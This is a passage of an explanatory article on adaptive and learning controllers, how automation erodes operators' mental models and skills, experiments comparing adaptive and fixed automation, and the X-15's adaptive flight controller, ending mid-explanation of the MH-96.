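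In *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, Galatolo and Lippi (2026) simulated a learning compensator that was meant to help a fixed controller hold a state near zero, within a range from −2 to 2. They trained it alongside a strong fixed controller, and it learned to offset part of that controller's action. When they switched to a gentler controller, the compensator kept offsetting the strong one's action, and the state left zero and gathered around −1.42 and 1.42. Even a compensator that had learned its training task perfectly would have made zero unstable after the switch. Further learning brought the state back, partly because the scattered states provided the varied data that the quiet training had lacked. Training with the gentler controller from the start avoided the problem.

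The speed of learning also mattered. In another set of runs, the system settled as long as the learning rate was below 2.0. Between 2.0 and about 2.19, the compensator's settings jumped back and forth at every step, but the state stayed within about 0.08 of zero. Above 2.19, the state swung across the whole range. An operator watching only the state would have noticed little until the learning rate was within a few per cent of 2.19. Learning slowly is safer but takes longer, particularly when the data vary little. Reducing the random disturbance from 0.18 to 0.10 lengthened the slowest part of the learning from about 2,300 steps to 78,000.

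This was a one-dimensional simulation, but researchers describe similar feedback in robots that use reinforcement learning. These robots often have a second network, the critic, which estimates how good each action is. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" that can begin when a robot trained in simulation starts work in the real world. The critic overrates an action in an unfamiliar situation, and training makes the robot take that action more often. This leads the robot into even less familiar situations, where the critic is even less accurate.

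Robots can also lose skills they already have. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a robot policy got worse and eventually failed at whole tasks when it kept learning with a fixed amount of random exploration. How fast it declined depended on the random seed, the number used to start a sequence of random choices. Two copies of the same robot could therefore deteriorate at different speeds for no reason an operator could observe.

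However, continued learning can work well. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), four-legged robots that kept learning after their initial training adapted to unforeseen changes in their bodies, surroundings and goals. Their success rates were up to 90 per cent better than those of the policy they started with. This required particular training methods, including ones that stop a network from gradually losing its ability to learn, so the success of self-adjustment can depend on details that an operator never sees.

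### What the stability guarantees assume

Several recent theorems cover controllers that learn while they run. Galatolo and Lippi proved that the controller and the process settle together if they start close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The process must also respond smoothly to changes in the controller, and the effect of its starting state must fade quickly. The theorem uses averages over all the states the process might be in, whereas a real controller has only a limited number of noisy samples. It also leaves out changing targets and stores of past experience, both common in practice.

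*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for systems with hidden dynamics as long as the mismatch between model and process stays below a threshold. A larger neural network can reduce the mismatch, but it may also lower the threshold. How these two effects balance is an open question, so a more accurate model is not necessarily safer.

Other guarantees require persistent excitation, and some do not cover the feedback that makes learning controllers difficult. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) analyses a controller that improves itself from data, but leaves to future work the case where the changing controller generates that data. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a convergence result for online learning. The paper assumes sufficiently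 informative data, and notes that exact bounds for data from a running control loop are still being researched.

Designers can get a narrower guarantee without excitation. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a system can stay within a safe region even if its estimates never become correct. In one example, a system moving at nearly constant speed stayed safe without ever learning the true parameters. The proof applies when the unknowns are parameters in a model of known form, and larger initial errors allow the system to come closer to the boundary. This guarantee may be more useful to an operator than accurate estimates, because it limits what the controller can do while its estimates are wrong.

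Vernade and colleagues point out that standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms such as SAC and TD3 have no comparable guarantees, and that some of the updates they rely on are known to diverge. The tutorial's demonstration combines a network trained with SAC, whose weights then stay fixed, with a classical adaptive controller for the joints of a simulated running robot. When the researchers halved the friction in the joints, the robot ran much worse with the network alone but recovered with the combination. To achieve this, they made the adaptation steps tiny, limited one of the settings to a narrow range and changed how the controller measured its error. The last change alone meant that the classical guarantees no longer applied.

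## What do operators lose when the tool's model replaces theirs?

If no theorem covers what an adaptive controller will do next, the operator has to judge whether it is still working properly. That judgement depends on the operator's mental model, which operators build and maintain largely by doing the work that the tool takes over.

### Two models of one plant

Imagine a chemical plant that cools its reactor with river water. The tool's process model is an equation for the heat that the water removes:

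P = kV(T − W).

Here V is how far the cooling valve is open, T is the temperature of the reactor, W is the temperature of the river, and k measures how well the cooling system works. On an ordinary day, the tool controls the reactor better than any operator could. After two years of data, it can hold the reactor within a fifth of a degree while it adjusts a dozen other valves. The operator's model is much rougher: more water makes the reactor cooler, the effect takes about ten minutes, and the river is warm in August.

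One morning k starts to fall. The tool has to keep kV constant to remove the same heat at the same temperatures, so it opens the valve further. A valve that is normally 50 per cent open will be 62.5 per cent open when k has fallen by a fifth, and fully open when k has halved. The reactor's temperature doesn't change until the valve is fully open. As k keeps falling after that, the temperature rises because the tool can't add more cooling.

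The operator has heard that a dredger started work upstream that morning. The equation has no term for dredgers, and the two years of data contain no example of one. But the operator can work out that silt is probably clogging the intake filter, that opening the valve draws in more, and that it would be better to slow the reaction and switch to the spare filter. The operator can also adapt when the plant's goals change. If the town asks the plant to use less water during a drought, the operator can decide which batches can wait, while the tool keeps minimising the cost function its designer gave it.

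The plant is safest with both the operator's model and the tool's, because an operator who can consider new causes can also choose a wrong one. For example, the operator might blame the dredger when a pump is failing, and the tool's record of k could help show which is responsible.

### How one model replaces the other

Operators can lose their model of the plant without anyone deciding to give it up. When the tool takes over routine work, they stop adjusting a valve by hand, so they no longer notice that it needs to be further open than yesterday. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers similarly report that with AI they break problems down less, use debugging tools less and read documentation less often.

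Next, the panel that showed flows and valve positions changes to show "cooling normal", which is the tool's conclusion. The operator then has to check conclusions, often without the information behind them. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, describe the same shift from producing work to evaluating it. Programmers in the studies they review found it harder to locate errors in generated code because they didn't understand it as well as code they had written.

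With less to do, one operator can watch three reactors. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (Følstad, Engen and colleagues, 2017) quotes someone involved in developing crowd-evacuation software who suggested cutting costs by having each member of staff monitor five times as many cameras. New recruits learn to run the tool instead of the plant, so their training gets shorter. Eventually the company removes the hand-operated valve because nobody has touched it for years. An operator who then suspects silt has no flow reading to check and no way to act on the suspicion.

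Each of these steps saves money, and some improve ordinary running. The cost appears only when the tool's model is wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects operators. It describes designers who see people as unreliable and try to remove them from the process. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble, and operators still have to do the tasks that designers found too difficult to automate, as well as monitor the machine.

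A hypothetical plant has 1,050 disturbances a year, of which 1,000 are routine and 50 are hard. Operators working by hand mishandle 10 of the routine ones and 10 of the hard ones, or about 2 per cent overall. A tool then takes over the routine ones. The operators still mishandle 10 of the 50 hard ones, so their error rate is now 20 per cent. They look about ten times worse before they have lost any skill, and they get 50 chances a year to practise instead of 1,050.

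Manual skill fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argues that a former expert who has only watched for years may control the plant like a novice. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

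Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. This knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching can't replace experience. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing. In manual plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act on very little information. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the usual actions may not work.

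Watching the machine doesn't keep the operator prepared. People are poor at watching for rare events, and automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it, as the opening valve did in the reactor. The operator also has no good basis for rejecting any particular decision if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the night operators went back to manual control unless a manager was there.

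Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift and practice on simulators. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

The paper is a five-page argument that draws on scattered studies. It doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how much damage the loss does.

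### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who had earlier introduced requisite variety, published a theorem that seems to offer mathematical support for preserving the operator's model. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby's best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. In other words, it minimises the entropy

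H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem: the simplest of the best regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system. This means that a function R = f(S) gives one response for each state, although several states may share a response. The reasoning is fairly simple. If a regulator responded to the same state in two ways with different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by favouring one of them. If both responses had the same outcome, one of them would be unnecessary.

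The theorem proves less than its title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly. Finally, it equates good regulation with low entropy in the outcome, but a predictable outcome can still be bad. For example, a reactor that always overheats to exactly the same temperature has an outcome entropy of zero.

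"Model" here means only that each state is matched to a response. A wall card listing a valve setting for each temperature would qualify, even though nobody could use it to explain anything or predict what will happen next. The 2025 paper proves a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, including one that senses only part of its surroundings. In that version, a regulator has a model if an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates, and the model may be trivial.

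So neither theorem shows that an operator must understand the plant. The better argument is that understanding helps operators handle states nobody listed in advance, such as a river full of silt. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't cover such states because it takes the list of states as given.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

An operator can lose track of a process within minutes without losing any skills. Human factors researchers call this being out of the loop and have studied it mostly in short experiments.

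In the best-known summary, a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of the task, for example choosing an action as well as analysing the information. Effect sizes were reported for few of the experiments, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse.

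On average, tau was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, also tended to fall (−0.29). The losses were greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

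These results are limited because only nine of the 18 experiments tested performance after a breakdown, most participants were students, and ranks give the direction of an effect but not its size.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not measurably worsen their handling of failures, and their situation awareness increased. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), an earlier set of slides by the same researchers, describes a study in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. The researchers expected the crews to fall out of the loop and had experts examine 17 probable cases,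 but concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study had not tested the effect, because the computer support never failed; the fault was a valve in the simulated plant that did not close. The awareness test checked whether crews knew which measurements were important, not what their current values were. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings suggested more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

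These criticisms narrow the nuclear result, but it still suggests that computer support that works correctly need not stop a trained crew from dealing with a plant fault, and may even help. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, likewise found the lowest workload and the most consistent performance at the highest level of automation in a complex control task, even during disruptions. It is less clear how experienced crews respond when the support gives wrong advice. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory results can settle such questions, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. None of these experiments measured how years of automation affect skill.

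### Lost skill and skill never learned

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, provides a useful notation. K₀ is what a person can do without the tool at the start, K₁ is what the same person can do without it later, and

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

A negative ΔK means that the person has lost skill. To attribute the loss to the tool, researchers also need to know what ΔK would have been without it. The most convincing design therefore randomly assigns people to work with or without the tool. It tests everyone unaided before and after, because performance with the tool's help doesn't measure K₀ or K₁.

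The best-known evidence of lost expertise comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months after. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the later procedures were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so the doctors could not have reserved particular patients for it. The study suggests that the doctors lost skill but does not prove it, because the comparison with the earlier months was not randomised, and a seasonal change or a different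 mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the percentage of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent after, but the difference between before and after was not statistically significant.

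The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, the trial also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of time.

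Randomised trials give firmer results for learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software developers (InfoQ, 2026) learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and was not significantly faster. Those who had the AI write the code scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

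The library was new to everyone in this trial, so nobody lost a skill, but the AI group gained less. In Fan's notation, ΔK was probably positive in both groups but smaller with AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also tested a skill that people already had. They gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent and the control group solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent but was still statistically significant. Each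 session lasted about 15 minutes, so missed practice and less willingness to try are more likely explanations than forgotten arithmetic.

The effect on unaided performance also depends on how the tool helps. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17 per cent, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

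Surveys and usage records are weaker evidence. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI use during practice to slower improvement. The link did not hold for programmers connected to elite competition teams. Because the programmers chose how to practise, the records can't show what caused the difference.

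The evidence is therefore stronger for Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators than for the claim that existing experts lose their skills. To show that automation erodes expertise, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced operators to work with or without automation for months or years, which few employers would allow.

### When total performance rises

Even a proven loss of skill may be worth accepting, because a patient cares more about what the doctor and the machine find together than about what the doctor would find alone. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports that, across 17,604 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 29.49 per cent of procedures with AI and 27.31 per cent without. The gain came mainly from very small adenomas, and detection of advanced ones did not improve.

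The plant with 1,050 disturbances shows how the sums can work out. By hand, the operators mishandled 20 cases a year. Suppose that the tool mishandles only one of the 1,000 routine cases, and that the operators, out of practice, now mishandle 15 of the 50 hard ones instead of 10. The total falls from 20 to 16 even though the operators have become worse at their job. If a failure in a hard case costs c times as much as one in a routine case, automation is the worse choice only when

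1 + 15c > 10 + 10c,

which means when c is greater than 1.8. In an office that sorts invoices, c may be close to 1. In a chemical plant, where a hard case might end in an explosion, it could be in the thousands.

Automation can also give people new things to do. Researchers developing a tool for air traffic management told Følstad and colleagues that automating small decisions would let controllers concentrate on larger ones. Developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) report using AI to do work they couldn't do before, although the paper warns that they may gradually lose skills and become too dependent on the tool. Some lost skills would never have helped anyway. Bainbridge accepts that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure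 are unacceptable.

But counting mishandled cases means treating the plant's purpose as fixed. When the town asks for less water during a drought, someone has to know what the plant can do without. Operators who no longer know can still type a new limit into the tool, but they have little basis for choosing it.

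## Is automation that adapts to its operator better than fixed automation?

Operators lose touch with work that a machine always does for them, so one remedy is to have the machine do it only some of the time. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of such adaptive automation as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as harmful as too much. A fixed division of labour can't keep workload in that range when the work comes in bursts.

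### One cycle of reallocation

In this invented example, a harbour controller directs ships and answers routine radio calls. A tool estimates the controller's workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and answers the routine calls itself when the estimate gets too high. In each cycle, the tool measures workload, compares the result with a threshold, reallocates the calls and informs the controller, and any of these steps can surprise the controller.

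*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes four possible triggers for adaptation: critical events, measurements of mental workload, bodily signals, and models of how well a pilot is likely to perform. The harbour tool might count ships, time the controller's replies or read a heart monitor, but none of these measures workload directly. A ship count doesn't include the extra work caused by one difficult captain, and replies slow down only once the controller is struggling. O'Hara and Higgins list speech and emotion among the things that disturb bodily signals, so an argument with a colleague could make the tool take over the radio even when traffic is light.

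Turning raw bodily signals into usable decisions is still an unsolved step. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, call it technically infeasible at present, and they calculated workload from the task instead. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, proposed estimating performance from brain signals, because relieving people of work can also make them less aware of hazards. They recorded brain signals from 70 construction workers judging photographs of building sites, but analysed the signals afterwards, so the workers never used an adaptive alarm.

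The tool can keep taking and returning the calls even when nothing in the harbour changes. This can happen if it takes them when the controller's workload is above 70 and returns them when it is below 70, and the calls account for 20 points. When workload reaches 75, the tool takes the calls and workload falls to 55. That is below the threshold, so the tool returns them, and workload goes back to 75. O'Hara and Higgins warn of this oscillation, particularly when the tool responds to bodily signals, which can rise and fall quickly.

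A designer can prevent it by using two thresholds, H for taking over and L for handing back. If taking over removes r points of workload, the tool will not oscillate under steady demands as long as

H − L ≥ r.

With H at 70 and L at 40, the gap of 30 is large enough. But the repair makes the tool harder to predict, because the same traffic can leave either the controller or the tool answering the calls. Suppose the demands are now 65. If the harbour has been getting busier, the controller is still answering the calls. If it is calming down after a rush, the tool is answering them, because the controller's workload is 45 and has not yet fallen below 40.

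Automation has to help with whatever is overloading the operator. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) compared two aids for people who operated a simulated ground robot while doing a visually demanding task. One gave spoken or other audible alerts, which reduced the demand on their vision. The other helped with driving, which was not overloading them. People with the alerts performed better and worried less, but reported more time pressure and effort.

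A change in automation can itself interrupt the operator. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues in which students played Tetris, sometimes with an automatic aid that showed where the block would land. Switching the aid on or off disrupted the students' mental rotation of the blocks. However, the switches followed a timetable, so they may have come at bad moments.

Operators need to know which tasks the automation is handling. A controller who wrongly believes that the tool is answering the radio will leave a ship without a reply, and one who wrongly believes that it isn't may send the ship a second, conflicting instruction. Pilots have similar trouble with autopilot modes. A message on the screen can prevent the mistake, but it appears when the controller is busiest, because the heavy workload is what triggered the change in automation.

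### The objection of Billings and Woods

The NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) presents the case for adaptive automation. If the machine helps only when the pilot can't handle the demands alone, the pilot flies by hand the rest of the time, and so stays practised and alert. Prinzel also quotes the engineer William Rouse's argument for letting the machine start helping without being asked, because the person who needs help is already overloaded and asking for it is one more task.

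Prinzel names Charles Billings and David Woods among the critics of adaptive automation. They objected in 1994 that a machine that changes the division of labour on its own becomes less predictable and adds to the operator's work.

The harbour tool illustrates both complaints, because it creates work for the controller that would not exist under a fixed division of labour. To predict who will be answering the radio in five minutes, the controller has to predict the traffic, the tool's estimate of the controller's workload, and whether that estimate will be approaching the two thresholds from above or below. When a change comes, the controller has to notice it, find out how far the tool has got with each call and pick up half-finished conversations.

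Much of the objection does not apply to adaptable automation, in which only the operator makes the change, because people are seldom surprised by changes they make themselves. But adaptable automation is open to Rouse's argument about the overloaded operator. How much each argument matters is an empirical question.

### Who should make the switch?

Vogl and colleagues tested this on 24 US Army aviators. On a desktop simulator, they did four tasks at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, balancing fuel tanks, responding to warning lights and setting radio frequencies. A program calculated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When workload rose above an upper limit, the program either took over a task or lit a switch to suggest that the pilot hand one over. When workload fell below a lower limit, the program either returned a task or suggested taking one back. Each pilot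 used each method for ten minutes with a panel showing the workload estimate and the limits, and for ten minutes without it.

The pilots understood the situation better and trusted the automation more when they made the switch themselves. On questions testing their understanding, they scored 0.85 out of 1 without the panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the program switched for them. Part of this difference may come from the test, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and pilots who had just pressed the switches could answer that more easily.

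However, the forced changes controlled workload better. Calculated workload averaged about 23 points with forced changes and about 25 with voluntary ones. More importantly, the standard deviation among pilots was less than 2 points with forced changes and more than 8 with voluntary ones. The program kept all the pilots' workloads in a similar range, as adaptive automation is supposed to do, whereas with voluntary switching workload depended on each pilot's habits.

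Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel added to workload and recommend hiding it by default. Their average scores give little support for this. The pilots were better at monitoring the lights, combining tasks and predicting what would happen next when the panel was visible.

Older experiments show the same trade-off. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study by Kidwell and colleagues in which students supervised several simulated vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they changed the automation themselves than when their performance triggered the changes, but their workload was higher. In a study by Li and colleagues, students moved a simulated robot arm. Performance was generally best and workload lowest with a combined system, in which either the student or poor performance could trigger a change and the student could override automatic changes. When asked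 about the two triggers separately, the students preferred their own commands, partly because unexpected automatic changes had sometimes confused them.

Under stress, neither automatic changes in automation nor changes made by the operator are clearly better. In one experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated process plant and then ran it for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. The automation changed in response to events for one group and in response to performance for another, while a third group changed it themselves. No group clearly performed best, although people who made their own changes managed the plant more actively.

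Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 studies, mostly of cars and aircraft. Overall performance tended to be better when the machine set the level of automation, while situation awareness and trust tended to be higher when the person did. The findings on workload conflicted. The review also reports that operators of adaptable automation, who set the level themselves, tend to change it as little as possible and so never learn how the rest of the system behaves.

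### Comparisons with fixed automation

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides the best-known evidence against a fixed division of labour. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. For everyone else, the task stayed automatic throughout.

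All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66 per cent. The study was the only one they found that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures.

The result supports giving people periods of manual control, but it is weaker support for having a machine determine when they need them. The first group took over at a set time, regardless of its members' state, and still improved. Operators can know in advance when a scheduled period will come, which avoids most of the Billings and Woods objection. Such a schedule also resembles Bainbridge's recommendation of a period of manual control in each shift.

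Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied how much the machine did and when. Students eliminated moving targets on a screen while monitoring a second task. According to O'Hara and Higgins, low levels of automation gave the best performance on the main task, and intermediate levels gave the best situation awareness. Alternating between manual and automatic control mainly affected workload and the second task. Johnson summarises the experiment more favourably, as evidence that both intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance. But here too the changes followed a timetable, so the experiment could not show whether responding to the operator's state adds any benefit.

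A study by Sebok and colleagues, also in O'Hara and Higgins's review, isolated that benefit. One group of students received help with a tracking task whenever their brain signals indicated a rising workload. A second group received help at the same times as the first, regardless of their own signals, and a third received it at random times. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two. Since everyone had help some of the time, the first group's advantage must have come from the timing of the help.

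Other comparisons are less encouraging. Cosenzo and colleagues had students look for threats while operating a simulated ground robot. When the number of targets rose, threat detection declined less with adaptive than with fixed automation, but it declined just as little with no automation. In a follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, more automation helped whether or not the students were busy, and switching between levels harmed performance when they were busiest, which is when Rouse expected machine initiative to be most useful.

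Many favourable results also come from unfair comparisons. Wilson and Russell improved performance by 50 per cent with an aid that responded to bodily signals. They compared it only with having no aid, so a permanent aid might have done just as well.

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions they cannot fully explain. The experiments support the narrower claim that adaptive automation can outperform fixed automation when it helps at the right time with the right task, and when the change in automation takes less of the operator's attention than it frees. A designer who can't measure workload reliably can't ensure the right timing and task, and would do better to combine fixed automation with scheduled manual turns.

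### Trading control and sharing it

All these systems use traded control, in which either the person or the machine does a given task at any moment. The alternative is shared control, in which both do the same task at the same time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate which to use in cars. They concentrate on haptic shared control, in which the automation applies a turning force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so the driver can feel the correction and push against it. One car can use both, for instance by sharing control of the steering and trading control of the speed through adaptive cruise control.

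The argument for sharing control is that it keeps the driver involved. A driver who shares the steering already has both hands on the wheel and can correct an error as it happens, whereas one who hands the steering over has to supervise the automation and take over when it reaches its limits. Sharing also leaves no handover for the driver to miss, which removes one source of the surprises that Billings and Woods feared.

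The other side argues that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. De Winter had argued earlier that shared control performs only slightly better than manual driving. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, is a form of traded control that acts when the driver has failed to. Supporters reply that shared control is meant to keep people able to catch the automation's errors, rather than to improve ordinary performance.

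De Winter and colleagues end by agreeing that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is plausible, because automation seldom needs correcting on an empty motorway but often does on a busier road. They also point out that few studies have compared the two directly.

Two driving studies in O'Hara and Higgins's review suggest that shared control has limits. Itoh and Inagaki tested three kinds of help for skilled drivers who were about to steer into a passing car in a simulator. A stiffer steering wheel, which resembles shared control, was about as effective as a simple alert. A system that overrode the driver was the most effective, though drivers liked it least. Petermeijer and colleagues found that continuous steering guidance harmed drivers' lane-keeping more than aids that left them to steer alone some of the time. Keeping both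 hands on the wheel may not maintain a driver's skill if the machine supplies most of the force.

### From students to trained operators

Most of the experiments in O'Hara and Higgins's review used students with little training, on desktop simulations much simpler than a real control room. Students are probably overloaded sooner than professionals, which would exaggerate the value of automatic help. They also lack practised routines for handing over work, which would exaggerate the disruption handovers cause. Because these errors have opposite effects on the measured benefit of adaptive automation, simply lowering that benefit would not correct the results.

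The aviators in Vogl and colleagues' experiment had an average of about 2,590 flight hours, but they were new to the handover system and needed to score only 60 per cent on each task to pass the training. The results therefore show how expert pilots handle an unfamiliar tool, which may differ from how they would handle it after a year of using it.

The finding that a period of manual work improves monitoring is the most likely to carry over to real plants, because experienced operators also pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. How much it would help there is unknown. The claim that adaptive automation preserves skill has much less support, since experiments lasting between 40 minutes and a few hours can't show what happens over years.

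The nuclear industry has mostly let operators choose the level of automation. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, they choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes during normal operation. The system changes mode itself only when it detects an abnormal condition or an emergency shutdown of the reactor, and then it returns to manual. This is the reverse of what Rouse proposed, because operators get more of the work just as the demands on them rise. NuScale, which designs small reactors, planned to have operators periodically do automated tasks by hand to maintain their skills.

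## What do aircraft accidents show about losing control to automation?

Accident records cover trained operators in real emergencies, sometimes second by second, whereas the experiments on dividing work between people and machines put nobody in danger. However, there are few such accidents, and each has many causes.

The best-documented accident involving adaptive automation is the loss of an X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three aircraft had ordinary controllers, while the third had an adaptive one, the Honeywell MH-96. The third aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, designated 3-65, on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive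 flight control.

### How the MH-96 worked

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a bomber released at 45,000 feet. On high flights it climbed above most of the atmosphere and then glided back. Its tail surfaces strongly affected the plane's motion in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of the climb. As a result, no single gain, K, which sets how strongly the controller moves the surfaces in response to an error, suited the whole flight.

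In a simplified steady case, the aircraft achieves a share

Kb ÷ (1 + Kb)

of the turning rate that the pilot asks for, where b is the effectiveness of the surfaces. If Kb is 9, the pilot gets 90 per cent. If b then falls to a ninth of its value and K stays the same, the pilot gets 50 per cent. The designers therefore wanted K to rise as b fell, and to be as high as possible at all times.

If the gain is too high, the control surfaces oscillate because each correction arrives late. The critical gain, at which oscillation starts, is roughly inversely proportional to b, so a gain that is safe in thin air can be far too high at lower altitudes.

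The MH-96 didn't measure b. It raised the gain until signs of oscillation appeared, then lowered it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, express the rule as

y = |F(δ)| − k,

where δ is the controller's output, F is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would show, and k is the amount of oscillation the designers tolerated. The gain went down when y was positive and up when it was negative.

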